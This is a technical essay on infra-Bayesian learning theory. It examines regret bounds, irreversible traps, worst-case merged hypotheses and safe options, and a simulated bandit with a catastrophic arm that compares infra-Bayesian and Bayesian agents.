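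| Laws | Source | Regret | What rules out permanent damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit laws with K actions | Matolcsi for learnability, Kosoy and Pathak for the rate | √(KT) | No action changes what the law allows in later rounds |
| Finite-state communicating laws | Matolcsi, crediting Kosoy without a proof | Average goes to zero, no rate | The agent can get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does |
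| Linear bandit laws | Kosoy | (R/S)·D_Z²·D_W^(5/6)·√T | No action changes what the law allows in later rounds |
| Linear bandit laws | Appel and Kosoy | (1/S + 1)·R·D_Z·√(D_W·T) | No action changes what the law allows in later rounds |
| Linear bandit laws with ball-shaped actions and outcomes | Kosoy and Pathak | √T, in polynomial time | No action changes what the law allows in later rounds |
| Episodic decision processes | Tian and colleagues | H²(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3) | Every episode starts afresh |
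| Episodic decision processes | Appel and Kosoy | H√(S³AT) | Every episode starts afresh |
| Episodic games with an unseen opponent | *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* | H^(3/2)·S·√(AT) | Every episode starts afresh |

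## Do the regret bounds survive irreversible actions?

The regret bounds do not provide general guarantees when actions can be irreversible. The theorems remain true, but most of them assume that no law on the agent's list allows permanent damage. If the world contains a trap anyway, the theorems guarantee at most the reward the agent could still earn after falling into it.

### Every environment is also a law

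An infra-Bayesian agent fails the three-door problem by the same margin as a Bayesian one. Any ordinary environment e and policy π together produce a single distribution over histories. That distribution forms a credal set with one element, which Aryal and colleagues describe as the hypothesis of someone who knows the environment exactly. The rule that maps each policy to its one-element set is a law, Λₑ.

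Under Λₑ, Murphy has only one option, so the worst-case value of π is its expected reward in e, and the value of the law is the expected reward of the best policy for e. The infra-Bayesian regret of π against Λₑ is the difference between the two, which is the ordinary regret of π in e. If the agent's list includes both door environments as separate laws, its regret is at least 0.4 against one of them for every discount factor γ. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* makes the same argument with the older pair of environments in which one action leads to heaven and the other to hell.

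Adding more laws to an unlearnable class cannot make it learnable. A family of policies that learns a class also learns every subset of it, so if two laws together are unlearnable, every class that contains both is too. Replacing the two laws with a single law that covers both changes the result, but the agent then aims for less reward.

Matolcsi proves that a countable class of environments is learnable if every finite part of it is, and the same proof works for laws. The agent numbers its hypotheses and follows a policy that does well on the first n, letting n grow slowly as γ approaches 1. A countable class of laws that is not learnable must therefore contain a finite subset that is not learnable. That subset has at least two laws, because a single law is always learnable by following the best policy for it.

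Sometimes the smallest such group has more than two members. Suppose an agent can cross one of three bridges to reach a permanent reward of 1. One bridge will collapse and leave the agent with 0 forever, and staying put also gives 0. If the agent knows the faulty bridge is one of two, it can cross the third. If any of the three could be faulty, its regret under each hypothesis is at least the probability that it crosses the bridge that collapses. These probabilities add up to 1 if the agent always crosses, so at least one regret is 1/3 or more. Staying put only increases the sum of the regrets.

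### How the assumptions exclude traps

The theorem about finite-state laws assumes that they are communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does. Every mistake is then temporary, and the share of discounted reward lost to it shrinks as the agent's planning horizon grows. For example, a mistake that wipes out all reward for the first 10,000 rounds loses about 63 percent of the discounted total at γ = 0.9999, 10 percent at γ = 0.99999 and 1 percent at γ = 0.999999. If the mistake wipes out all reward forever, the loss is 100 percent at any γ.

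This assumption is stronger than it sounds because it must hold whatever Murphy does. Suppose the agent can try to repair a broken valve. If, under the law, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.01 whatever happened before, the agent needs at most 100 attempts on average, and the damage is temporary. If the law allows any probability, Murphy can make every attempt fail. The agent therefore needs to know that each kind of damage has some positive minimum chance of repair. If it knows nothing about repairs, it must treat the damage as permanent, even if repairs would work.

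If an agent can never reset, its rate of learning also depends on how long recovery takes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), an overview of open problems in the mathematical theory of agents, explains that regret bounds in this setting grow with the *diameter* of the model. The diameter is the expected time the agent needs to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect, and it is infinite if the model contains a trap.

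A finite diameter also rules out harmless irreversible changes. A star ages whatever the agent does, so no policy can return the world to a state with a younger star. Kosoy points out that pure sequence prediction doesn't need a finite diameter, and suggests combining the two settings by splitting the state into a background, which the agent cannot influence, and a foreground, which it can. Only the foreground would need a finite diameter. Kosoy presents this as a research direction and does not prove a bound for it.

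Even without traps, learning can take too long to be useful. In another of Kosoy's examples, an agent types bits into a terminal. The correct password leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per round while the agent stays there, and a wrong one sends the agent back to the start. If the password has 30 bits, an agent that knows it can reach the reward from anywhere in at most 59 steps. An agent that doesn't know it needs more than 500 million attempts on average, or about 16 billion rounds. No mistake is permanent, and the agent would learn the password in a long enough life. But in a life of a billion rounds, it has about a 3 percent chance of finding the password, so it will probably get no reward. Kosoy uses the example to show that regret cannot always be bounded by a fixed power of the model's complexity and diameter.

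Restarting the world after each episode also excludes traps. Suppose the agent faces the three doors again at the start of every episode, and the good door stays the same. The agent opens A in the first episode, sees the result, and chooses correctly from then on. It loses at most one episode's reward, so after a thousand episodes its average regret is at most 0.001.

Kosoy said in an online discussion that something like "there are no traps" is clearly sufficient for learnability, and gave the simple case of a finite list of laws about separate episodes.

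1. For each of the N laws on the list, find the policy with the highest worst-case value over one episode.
2. Treat these N policies as the arms of a bandit, and use the Exp3 algorithm to choose one for each episode.
3. If a law is true, its policy has an expected reward of at least the law's value in every episode, whatever happened in earlier ones.
4. By the usual Exp3 bound, the regret against every true law over T episodes is therefore at most about √(NT), ignoring logarithms.

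With 100 laws and a million episodes, the regret bound is about 10,000, or 0.01 per episode. Step 3 fails if damage carries over between episodes. If another policy destroys something that later episodes need, the best policy for the true law may earn nothing from then on.

The agent may also need many restarts. In the earlier example of a task with ten steps, five states and three actions, the bound of Appel and Kosoy falls below 1 per episode only after about 37,500 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. An episode's value there is at most 1, so the bound is consistent with losing everything in every episode up to that point. This might be acceptable for a simulator or a large fleet of cheap drones. The operator of a single spacecraft has only one episode if the first serious mistake destroys the craft.

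### A bound that guarantees nothing

A bandit law has no states in which to record damage, yet it is true only if the environment obeys it after every possible history. The following illustrative world has two arms, S for "safe" and R for "risky":

- S pays 0.6 per round until the agent first pulls R.
- R pays 1 the first time the agent pulls it. After that, both arms pay 0 forever.

Over a long life, the agent can do no better than about 0.6 per round, which it gets by always pulling S.

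A bandit law that is true of this world must allow every outcome that can follow any history. S gives a reward of 0.6 after some histories and 0 after others, so its credal set must contain both a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and a guaranteed reward of 0. The credal set for R must likewise contain guaranteed rewards of 1 and 0. Murphy can therefore choose a reward of 0 whichever arm the agent pulls, so every true bandit law has a value of 0.

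The regret bound still holds, but it only guarantees an average reward of at least 0 minus an error term, which every agent meets because rewards are never negative. For example, an agent that pulls S nine times and then R earns 6.4 in total. Over a million rounds, it earns almost 0.6 less per round on average than an agent that always pulls S, yet it satisfies the bound for every true law.

The law "S always pays 0.6" must be rejected because it fails in some histories, even though an agent that always pulls S would never reach them. The regret bound would cover such an agent, because its rewards are the same as in a world where R is harmless and the law is true. But an agent that can learn all bandit laws does not always pull S, as the following calculation shows.

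1. Suppose an algorithm has regret of at most 10,000 over a million rounds against every bandit law.
2. One of these laws says that S always pays 0.6 and R always pays 1. Under that law, every pull of S costs the agent 0.4. The agent can therefore pull S at most 25,000 times on average, so its first pull of R comes after at most 25,000 rounds on average.
3. Until the first pull of R, the world with the trap looks exactly the same. The agent therefore pulls R just as early there.
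4. It earns at most 25,000 × 0.6 + 1, or about 15,000, which is 0.015 per round instead of 0.6.

Low regret on bandit laws therefore forces the agent to cause the disaster, and a better bound forces the agent to cause it sooner. None of the bandit laws contains a trap, so the class satisfies the no-traps condition. But that condition applies to the agent's hypotheses, and the actual world can still contain a trap that none of them describes.

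If the damage is only partial, the bound still guarantees some reward. Suppose that after the first pull of R, S pays 0.4 instead of 0. The law "S always pays at least 0.4" is then true, and an agent that learns all bandit laws will average at least about 0.4. More generally, suppose the damage leaves every action with an expected reward of at most d. A true bandit law must allow each action's expected reward to be this low, so its value is at most d. The same holds for laws about episodes if the damage lasts from one episode to the next.

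The same limit applies to communicating laws, for a different reason. If such a law is true, it must allow the damaged world after R, and it must also give the agent a route back to the starting state. But in the actual world the reward remains at most d whatever the agent does, even after the agent has followed that route. The law must therefore also allow a permanent reward of at most d from the starting state, so its value is at most d.

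If the agent's list contains only laws of these kinds, the bounds guarantee at most the reward still available after the worst damage.

### Laws that remember

A law can give a better guarantee if it depends on whether the damage has occurred. For example, the law "as long as R is untouched, S yields at least 0.6" places no restriction on R or on anything after the first pull of R. This law holds in the world with the trap, and its value is 0.6 because the agent can pull S forever. If it is the only law on the list, the agent learns it immediately by always pulling S.

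This law is not communicating, because no action leads from "R touched" back to "R untouched". It shows that the absence of traps is not necessary for learning, even if it is sufficient. (The program written by Aryal and colleagues could not use this law, because it handles only problems without states.)

Suppose we add the same law with R and S swapped, "as long as S has not been pulled, R gives a reward of at least 0.6", which also has a value of 0.6. Let p be the probability that the agent pulls S first.

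- Under the original law, Murphy can make S pay 0.6 until the agent touches R, and make everything else pay 0. The agent then gets nothing if it pulls R first, so its average reward is at most 0.6p and its regret is at least 0.6(1 − p).
- Under the mirror-image law, the agent can get nothing if it pulls S first, so its regret is at least 0.6p.

The two lower bounds add up to 0.6, so the agent's regret is at least 0.3 per round under one of the laws, however long it runs. Choosing the first arm with a fair coin and then staying with it gives a regret of exactly 0.3 under both. If the agent has a prior over the two laws, it pulls the arm that is better under the more probable law, but it cannot safely check its choice. Both laws leave most of the world undescribed, so replacing exact models with partial ones does not remove the conflict.

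The two laws become learnable, even though both still contain a trap, if the agent can test them safely. Suppose it can spend a round looking at a warning light instead of pulling an arm, for a reward of 0. The light is green under the original law and red under the mirror-image law. The agent looks once and then pulls the correct arm forever, so its total regret is 0.6, or less than one millionth per round over a million rounds.

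An unreliable light can also be enough. Suppose that under each law the light shows the correct color with probability at least 0.9 on every look, whatever came before. The agent can look 45 times and follow the majority. It loses 27 in reward by looking, and the chance of a wrong majority is below one in a million, so the total regret over a million rounds is less than 28.

However, Murphy can keep the test from working if the two laws are too vague. Suppose the original law puts the probability of green between 0.4 and 0.9, and the mirror-image law puts it between 0.1 and 0.6. Under either law, Murphy can make the light green exactly half the time, so looking gives the agent no information and its regret is again at least 0.3 under one of the laws. A Bayesian who replaced each interval with its midpoint, 0.65 or 0.35, could tell the hypotheses apart after enough looks, but the conclusion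 would be unreliable if the midpoints were wrong. A wider credal set makes a law more likely to be true but harder to distinguish from other laws by safe observation.

These examples suggest that an agent can learn despite traps if it can distinguish the hypotheses that call for conflicting actions without taking any action that would do permanent damage under one of them. Matolcsi gives a stricter rule of thumb, that a class is learnable if no short mistake does too much damage in any of its environments. The pair of laws with the reliable light fails that test, since one pull of the wrong arm is ruinous under either law, but the agent can still learn it.

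### What the theory's developers say about traps

This is consistent with what Kosoy and Matolcsi say about the theory. Matolcsi writes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good model of what an agent should do when there may be traps. Matolcsi considers this a serious limitation because the real world is full of traps, "most notably death", but also sees it as a separate problem that infra-Bayesianism does not try to solve.

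Kosoy agrees that the problems are separate. Kosoy called infra-Bayesianism "(to first approximation) orthogonal to dealing with traps" in an online reply to a researcher whose pessimistic agent avoids traps but needs a correct model among its hypotheses. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists traps and non-realizability as different subproblems. On AXRP, the host asked whether someone who became an infra-Bayesian at 40 would still get any guarantees. Kosoy expected the usual ones to apply from then on, but said they typically assume a reversible environment and called handling irreversible actions "a different question".

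Traps and the lack of an exact model are separate problems mathematically, but they often occur together in practice. Kosoy notes that traps are an especially serious problem when there are other agents, because those agents have memories. If nothing can erase those memories, the environment is irreversible. For example, a trading partner might refuse all further business after a single broken promise. Other agents are also a major reason for using infra-Bayesian laws, since an agent usually can't model them exactly. An agent that deals with people or other machines may therefore need partial laws in the same situations where reversibility is least plausible.

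An agent could give up on low regret and maximize its expected reward under a prior, but even this policy can be hard to compute. Kosoy reports that if the environments can contain traps, finding a policy close to the Bayes-optimal one is NP-hard, even with only a few deterministic hypotheses. Since every ordinary environment is also a law, planning with a prior over laws is at least as hard in general.

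## Can worst-case reasoning make the agent avoid a trap, and at what price?

An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid the trap at the three doors if its designer puts both possible environments into a single law. Door C gives a reward of 0.6 in every round, while one of doors A and B gives 1 and the other gives 0. If the agent lists the two environments as separate hypotheses, its regret is at least 0.4 in one of them. Under the merged law, C still gives 0.6, and Murphy chooses whether A or B is the good door.

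Suppose the agent opens the doors with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C. It earns p_A + 0.6·p_C if A is good and p_B + 0.6·p_C if B is good. Murphy picks the lower figure, so the policy's worst-case value is

min(p_A, p_B) + 0.6·p_C.

Opening A and opening B are each worth 0. Tossing a fair coin between them is worth 0.5 if Murphy cannot foresee the result. Opening C is worth 0.6, and no random choice among the doors is better, because the smaller of p_A and p_B is at most half of 1 − p_C. The value of the law is therefore 0.6. The agent opens C and has zero infra-Bayesian regret for every discount factor γ.

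In the framework of *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Murphy responds to the action the agent actually takes, so the coin toss is worth 0. The agent takes C in either version.

However, the agent still earns 0.6 in a world where the best policy earns 1, so its shortfall against the true environment is 0.4. Its infra-Bayesian regret is zero only because the benchmark fell from 1 to 0.6. The agent reaches this benchmark without learning anything, and however long it stays behind door C, it knows no more about A and B than it did at the start.

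### A Bayesian at the same doors

A Bayesian agent that assigns probability q to "A is the good door" takes C only if q is between 0.4 and 0.6. To compare the two kinds of agent, suppose that many agents face the doors once each, and that A is the good door in a certain share of cases. The table shows their average rewards.

| Share of cases in which A is good | Agent with the merged law | Bayesian with q = 0.9 | Bayesian with q equal to the true share |
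|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The merged law never does better than an accurate prior, but it does better than the prior q = 0.9 whenever A is good in fewer than 60 percent of cases. Which comparison matters depends on where the prior comes from. If q = 0.9 is based on records of a thousand similar doors, it contains information that the merged law discards. If the designer chose the figure for convenience, the Bayesian agent risks a permanent loss on the basis of an arbitrary number.

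If the agent averaged over the law's credal set instead of taking the worst case, it would be a Bayesian again, as Kosoy pointed out in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). In the door example, averaging gives a single value of q. An even average gives q = 0.5 and the agent takes C, but an average weighted toward one end of the set can make it open A or B.

A designer with some evidence might prefer a narrower law, which puts the probability that A is good between q_min and q_max. Door A's worst-case value is then q_min and door B's is 1 − q_max, so the agent takes C unless q_min is above 0.6 or q_max is below 0.4. If q_max is 0.9, raising q_min from 0.59 to 0.61 switches the agent from C to A.

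The narrower law also loses the guarantee. If the good door is already fixed when the agent arrives, the actual probability is either 0 or 1, and the range from 0.61 to 0.9 contains neither, so the law is false in both worlds and the agent can receive 0. The merged law includes both values, so it is true whichever door is good.

### Putting the exact hypotheses back

A designer might keep the merged law as a safeguard and also list the two exact environments, in case the agent can do better than 0.6. Vanishing regret on the whole list is then impossible again, because the agent's regret against one of the exact environments is at least 0.4, with or without the merged law. Choosing door C gives no regret against the merged law but a regret of 0.4 against each exact environment.

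The merged law can still make the agent more cautious if it uses a prior over the three laws. With weights w_A, w_B and w_M, door A is worth w_A, door B is worth w_B, and door C is worth 0.6. The agent opens A only if w_A is above 0.6, which cannot happen if the merged law has a weight of 0.4 or more. For example, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, door A is worth 0.5 and the agent takes C. A Bayesian that split the merged law's 0.3 equally between the two exact environments would value door A at 0.65 and open it.

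To get vanishing regret, the designer has to remove both exact hypotheses from the list, even though one of them describes the world perfectly. The designer must therefore decide beforehand which uncertainties the agent should leave unresolved. The agent cannot make this decision from experience, because it would have to open A or B to get that experience.

### Merging when mistakes are reversible

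Merging hypotheses can reduce the agent's reward if it could have tested them safely. Suppose one slot machine always pays 0.5, another pays the same unknown amount every time, either 0.9 or 0.2, and the agent can switch machines at any time. If the two possibilities are separate hypotheses, the agent can try the second machine once and then stay with the better one. Its regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

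If a single law covers both possibilities, the agent compares the worst case of each plan. Never trying the second machine guarantees 0.5. Trying it once lowers the value by 0.3·(1 − γ) if it turns out to pay 0.2. At γ = 0.99999 that loss is 0.000003, so this plan guarantees only 0.499997. An agent that strictly maximizes its worst-case value therefore never tries the second machine, and gives up the chance to earn 0.9 for nearly its whole life. If the two possibilities were separate hypotheses, a weight of one in 100,000 on the second machine paying 0.9 would be enough to justify the test.

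Merging does not always discourage testing. Suppose the agent at the three doors can spend one round, for a reward of 0, looking through a keyhole to see which door is good. If it then opens that door, it earns γ in both worlds. The agent looks because this raises its worst case from 0.6 to γ, which is almost 1 over a long life. At the slot machines, information helps only if the second machine is good, so it does not improve the worst case, in which Murphy makes that machine bad.

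The agent could also choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as *minimax regret*. Kosoy noted in an online discussion that this rule reduces to ordinary worst-case choice if the hypotheses can depend on the reward function. One way to make them depend on it is to give each environment an offset, of the kind used in the infra-Bayesian update rule, equal to 1 minus the best reward available there.

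In the slot-machine example, the offset is 0.1 if the second machine is good and 0.5 if it is bad. Never trying that machine scores 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 if it is good and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 if it is bad, so the worst-case score is 0.6. Trying it once scores at least 0.999997 in both cases, so the agent tries it. In the door example, the best reward is 1 in both environments, so both offsets are 0 and the agent still takes C.

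This method removes the needless loss at the slot machines but not the loss of 0.4 at the doors. The designer also has to work out the best achievable reward in every environment the law allows, and laws are useful largely because they leave such details out.

### Caution needs a safe option

Without door C, worst-case reasoning gives the agent no way to be careful, because doors A and B are both worth 0. If the agent cannot randomize, the value of the merged law is 0 and every policy has zero regret, including one that opens the bad door. If the agent has a coin that Murphy cannot foresee, the value is 0.5 and the agent tosses the coin to choose a door. It then has zero infra-Bayesian regret but a 50 percent chance of earning nothing forever.

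A safe option must also guarantee enough reward for the agent to choose it. If the law allows door C to give any reward from 0.4 to 0.7, C is worth only 0.4, and an agent that can flip an unpredictable coin prefers to use it to choose between A and B, which is worth 0.5. If the agent knows nothing about C, then C is worth 0, like A or B alone. Doing nothing also counts as safe only if some law guarantees a tolerable result. For a spacecraft's controller, such a law might guarantee that the batteries keep charging while the craft waits.

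In the discussion below *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*, Matolcsi gives a milder example of a safe option. An agent that doesn't know whether a probability is above or below 50 percent may refuse to bet at even odds on either side, as people often do. It can refuse because it knows what not betting is worth. Door C likewise lets the agent decline to bet on A or B.

Even a good safe option doesn't protect the agent from risks that have definite probabilities. *Knightian uncertainty*, an essay that rejects the worst-case rule, shows this with a "Game of Drawers". The player faces one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B.

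| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (expected gain $3) | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (expected gain $5) | Gain $10 |

If the player has Knightian uncertainty about the box, drawer A guarantees an expected gain of $3 and drawer B guarantees $2. The rule selects drawer A, and the player almost certainly loses $1,000, even though drawer B never loses money. A Bayesian who valued money the same way would choose drawer A only if the probability of Box 1 was above five sixths. The essay concludes that the rule picks out "a single type of uncertainty against which to play defensively" and gambles on the rest.

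Counting a loss of $1,000 more heavily would change the player's choice, but the caution would then come from the reward function rather than the worst-case rule. The same problem applies to traps. Suppose a fourth door gives a reward of 1 forever with probability 0.61 and 0 forever otherwise. Its expected value is 0.61, so the agent prefers it to door C and accepts a 39 percent chance of permanent ruin.

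### When every action might be fatal

Some disasters could happen whatever the agent does, so no option is completely safe. How they affect the agent's choice depends on whether the agent gives them a weight or treats them with Knightian uncertainty. The table adds two possibilities to the merged door law. Under "doom" every policy earns 0, and under "bliss" every policy earns 1.

| Laws the agent considers | Door C | Fair coin between A and B | Door A |
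|---|---|---|---|
| Merged door law alone | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mixture: 95% door law, 5% doom | 0.57 | 0.475 | 0 |
| Mixture: 95% door law, 5% bliss | 0.62 | 0.525 | 0.05 |
| Knightian uncertainty between door law and doom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Knightian uncertainty between door law and bliss | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding bliss or doom to a mixture does not change the ranking of the options. Under Knightian uncertainty, adding bliss is harmless because Murphy never chooses it, but adding doom makes all the options equal, so the agent has no reason to prefer C and may open A.

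If the options differ even slightly when the disaster happens, that difference decides the choice. This is why the gambler in the discussion of Diffractor and Vanessa's post keeps gambling if the meteor has a weight of 5 percent, but says goodbye to loved ones under full Knightian uncertainty.

There are many possibilities between these two cases. Suppose a law allows the meteor any probability from 0 to m. Both activities are worth least when the probability is m, so with the same rewards as in the earlier calculation, their worst-case values are

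- 0.7·(1 − m) for gambling
- 0.3·(1 − m) + 0.05·m for saying goodbye.

Gambling is better as long as m is below 8/9. The gambler can tolerate a lot of Knightian uncertainty about the meteor, provided the law sets a reasonable upper limit on its probability. Under full Knightian uncertainty, m = 1 and the ordinary day has no influence on the choice. Another reader asked about the danger of having a stroke in the next few seconds, and the reply was similarly that one of the agent's laws can limit the probability of a stroke, and that the agent can learn that law and plan with it.

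The agent may still take precautions that only slightly lower the value of an ordinary day. Diffractor and Vanessa's discussion gives the example of calling one's parents. Suppose a phone call lowers the value of a day's gambling from 0.7 to 0.699, but makes the day worth 0.05 instead of 0 if the meteor strikes. With a 5 percent weight on the meteor, gambling without the call is worth 0.665 and gambling after the call is worth about 0.667, so the agent calls and then gambles.

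Some precautions are irreversible. A reader in the same discussion worried that the agent would destroy resources to keep Murphy from using them. Suppose Murphy can do more damage under one law when more energy is available, while the world behaves normally under another. Burning all the energy guarantees 0.3 under both laws, while acting normally yields 0 under the first and 1 under the second.

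With Knightian uncertainty between the laws, the agent burns the energy, because burning it is worth 0.3 and acting normally is worth 0 in the worst case. In a mixture, the expected value of acting normally equals the weight on the normal law, so the agent burns the energy only if that weight is below 0.3. According to the reply, a real agent would probably act normally and burn energy only if things started to go badly. But if the agent has full Knightian uncertainty between the two laws and only these two options, worst-case reasoning makes it cause permanent damage as a precaution.

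### Is the guarantee worth the price?

The case for merging is strongest when an opponent can respond to the agent's policy. If someone who knows the policy decides which door is good, the merged law describes the situation accurately, and no policy can guarantee more than door C does. Kosoy said on AXRP that infra-Bayesian agents trivially get optimal performance in zero-sum games, because they already plan as if they were playing one.

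The guarantee is also valuable when the designer has no good basis for a prior and the agent gets only one attempt. If a thousand agents face similar doors, the first few hundred results give later agents a reasonable estimate of how often A is good. The designer of a single spacecraft has no such record, and may reasonably accept a certain 0.6 instead of risking everything on a guess about A and B.

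Worst-case reasoning loses the most when the law includes the dangerous possibility but that possibility is actually rare. If A is good in 99 percent of cases, an agent that always takes C gets 0.39 less on average than one that always opens A. Aryal and colleagues measured a loss of this kind in simulations. More data won't reduce the loss if the law leaves the question open in every case, because the agent then has no hypothesis under which past results help predict the next door.

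The theory gives the designer little help in deciding what to include in a law. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* asked how the set of environments is determined, since an agent that included every possible environment would do "some crazy things". Regulators have a similar problem when they cannot assign probabilities to bad outcomes. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* calls the worst-case rule tempting in such cases but warns that it has serious problems.

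Kosoy defends worst-case reasoning on the grounds that it provides guarantees. In an online discussion, Kosoy mentioned an unpublished theorem showing that, under mild assumptions, virtually any guarantee a designer might want is equivalent to good worst-case performance under some law. If so, most objections to excessive caution are objections to a particular law, and a better law would answer them. The designer would still have to find that law before the agent acts, and in the three-door example even the best law cannot guarantee more than 0.6 in both worlds.

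## What happened when an infra-Bayesian agent was tested on a bandit with a catastrophic arm?

In simulations, an infra-Bayesian program mostly avoided an arm that occasionally caused a huge loss, but a Bayesian with an accurate prior avoided it just as well. Aryal and colleagues published the program in 2026 and present it as the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles only problems with no states and finitely many outcomes, so the catastrophe is a large loss in one round, with no permanent damage.

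### How the program works

The program represents a credal set by its corners, because the lowest expected reward always occurs at one of them. Suppose one arm succeeds with probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and another with probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The possible pairs of probabilities form a square, so checking its four corners is enough to find the worst case for any choice between the arms. The program stores each corner with the scale and offset used by the update rule, and discards any point that can never determine the lowest value.

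The program also compresses the agent's history to the number of pulls N and the number of successes R for each arm, because the order of results doesn't matter in a bandit with fixed success rates. If a hypothesis gives weight cᵢ to the success rate pᵢ, the probability of a particular history is the sum of cᵢ·pᵢᴿ·(1 − pᵢ)ᴺ⁻ᴿ. For example, if the success rates 0.3 and 0.7 start with equal weights, two successes in three pulls raise the weight on 0.7 from 0.5 to 0.7, as Bayes' rule requires.

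A designer builds the agent's beliefs by combining exact hypotheses, either giving them weights or leaving Knightian uncertainty between them. The designer can also nest one operation inside the other. In each round, the agent computes the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list, which includes some randomized policies, and samples an action from the policy with the best worst-case value.

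As a check, Aryal and colleagues ran the program on four ordinary two-armed bandits with all the uncertainty expressed as weights. Its choices and regret matched those of a standard Bayesian agent exactly. They also ran it on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in a visible box and $10 in a second box if the predictor expected the agent to leave the first. The agent took only the second box whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 55 percent, which is the best policy. It knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so this test involved no learning.

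### An arm that keeps paying more

The first test of Knightian uncertainty used the two intervals above. Arm 1 pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism picks new probabilities within these limits each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, because that arm guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for arm 1.

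The agent keeps pulling arm 2 even if arm 1 pays more every time. If the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.4, it earns an average of 0.3 less per round than it would from arm 1, forever. Aryal and colleagues call this correct because an adversary could make arm 1 look attractive and then lower its payout once the agent switches.

Over many rounds, however, an agent can guard against that trick without ignoring the evidence. If it uses the Exp3 algorithm, its long-run average reward is at least about 0.4 whatever the mechanism does, and approaches 0.7 if arm 1 keeps giving 0.7. Always pulling arm 2 has a better guarantee than Exp3, but the difference shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows.

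The comparison with Bayesian agents is also weak, because each Bayesian in this test was certain of one corner of the square. Arm 1 looks better only at the corner with probabilities 0.7 and 0.4. Always pulling arm 2 loses at most 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, while always pulling arm 1 can lose 0.5. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the square would also choose arm 2.

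### The trap bandit

The second test has two arms and a possible catastrophe. At the start of each run, the simulator creates a world as follows.

1. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. A fair coin decides which is which.
2. The world is "risky" with probability α and "safe" otherwise.
3. In a safe world, each pull pays 1 or 0.
4. In a risky world, the better arm also has a small chance of paying −1000 on each pull. The worse arm is unchanged.

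If the experiment's rewards were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the catastrophe would be worth 0, and the ordinary payouts of 0 and 1 would become about 0.999 and 1.

The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is safe or risky. It pulls the arm with the higher worst-case expected reward and breaks ties at random. A greedy Bayesian has the same prior over the arms, but also assigns a probability to the world being risky, and pulls the arm with the higher expected reward. Another Bayesian uses *Thompson sampling*, drawing one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and pulling the best arm for that hypothesis.

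Aryal and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for an agent that knows the true world. They score each pull by its expected loss, whether or not the catastrophe happens.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
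| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The paper doesn't state the number of rounds or the chance of a catastrophe, but the results imply about 100 rounds and a 1 percent chance per pull. At 1 percent, the trapped arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3. The other arm averages 0.3, so each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 by comparison. The median of 9.6 then corresponds to one such pull, 28.8 to three, and 960 to 100. In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm loses 0.4, so 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls and 40 to 100. The catastrophe rates also fit, since an agent that pulls the trapped arm 100 times has a 63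 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.

### Why two of the agents do equally well

Both arms have a lower expected reward if the world is risky. Murphy therefore always chooses the risky world, and the infra-Bayesian agent acts as if it were certain of being in one. A greedy Bayesian that considers the world 99 percent likely to be risky makes practically the same choices, which explains why the results match.

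Neither agent can tell the arms apart on the first pull, so each picks the trapped arm half the time. In a risky world the higher-paying arm is the trapped one, so the infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm pays more in order to avoid it. If its first pull pays 1, it has probably found the higher-paying arm, so it switches to the other. Early luck can mislead it, and in the worst 5 percent of runs it pulls the trapped arm about 15 times or more.

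The greedy Bayesian with a 1 percent prior does the opposite. Let q be its probability that the world is risky, and suppose it already knows which arm pays more. That arm has an expected reward of

0.7·(1 − q) − 9.3·q = 0.7 − 10q,

which falls below the other arm's 0.3 once q exceeds 4 percent. At 1 percent, the agent pulls the trapped arm. Every pull without a catastrophe makes the arm look slightly safer, and after 50 of them q has dropped to about 0.6 percent. When the catastrophe comes, it proves that the world is risky and shows which arm is trapped, so the agent switches for good. The median regret of 609.6 corresponds to about 63 pulls.

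The Bayesian's prior probability that the world is risky therefore only has to be above 4 percent. A prior of 10 percent would also be badly wrong when 99 percent of worlds are risky, but a greedy Bayesian with that prior would avoid the trapped arm almost as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is that its designer doesn't have to choose this probability, which helps if the designer might otherwise set it below 4 percent without good evidence.

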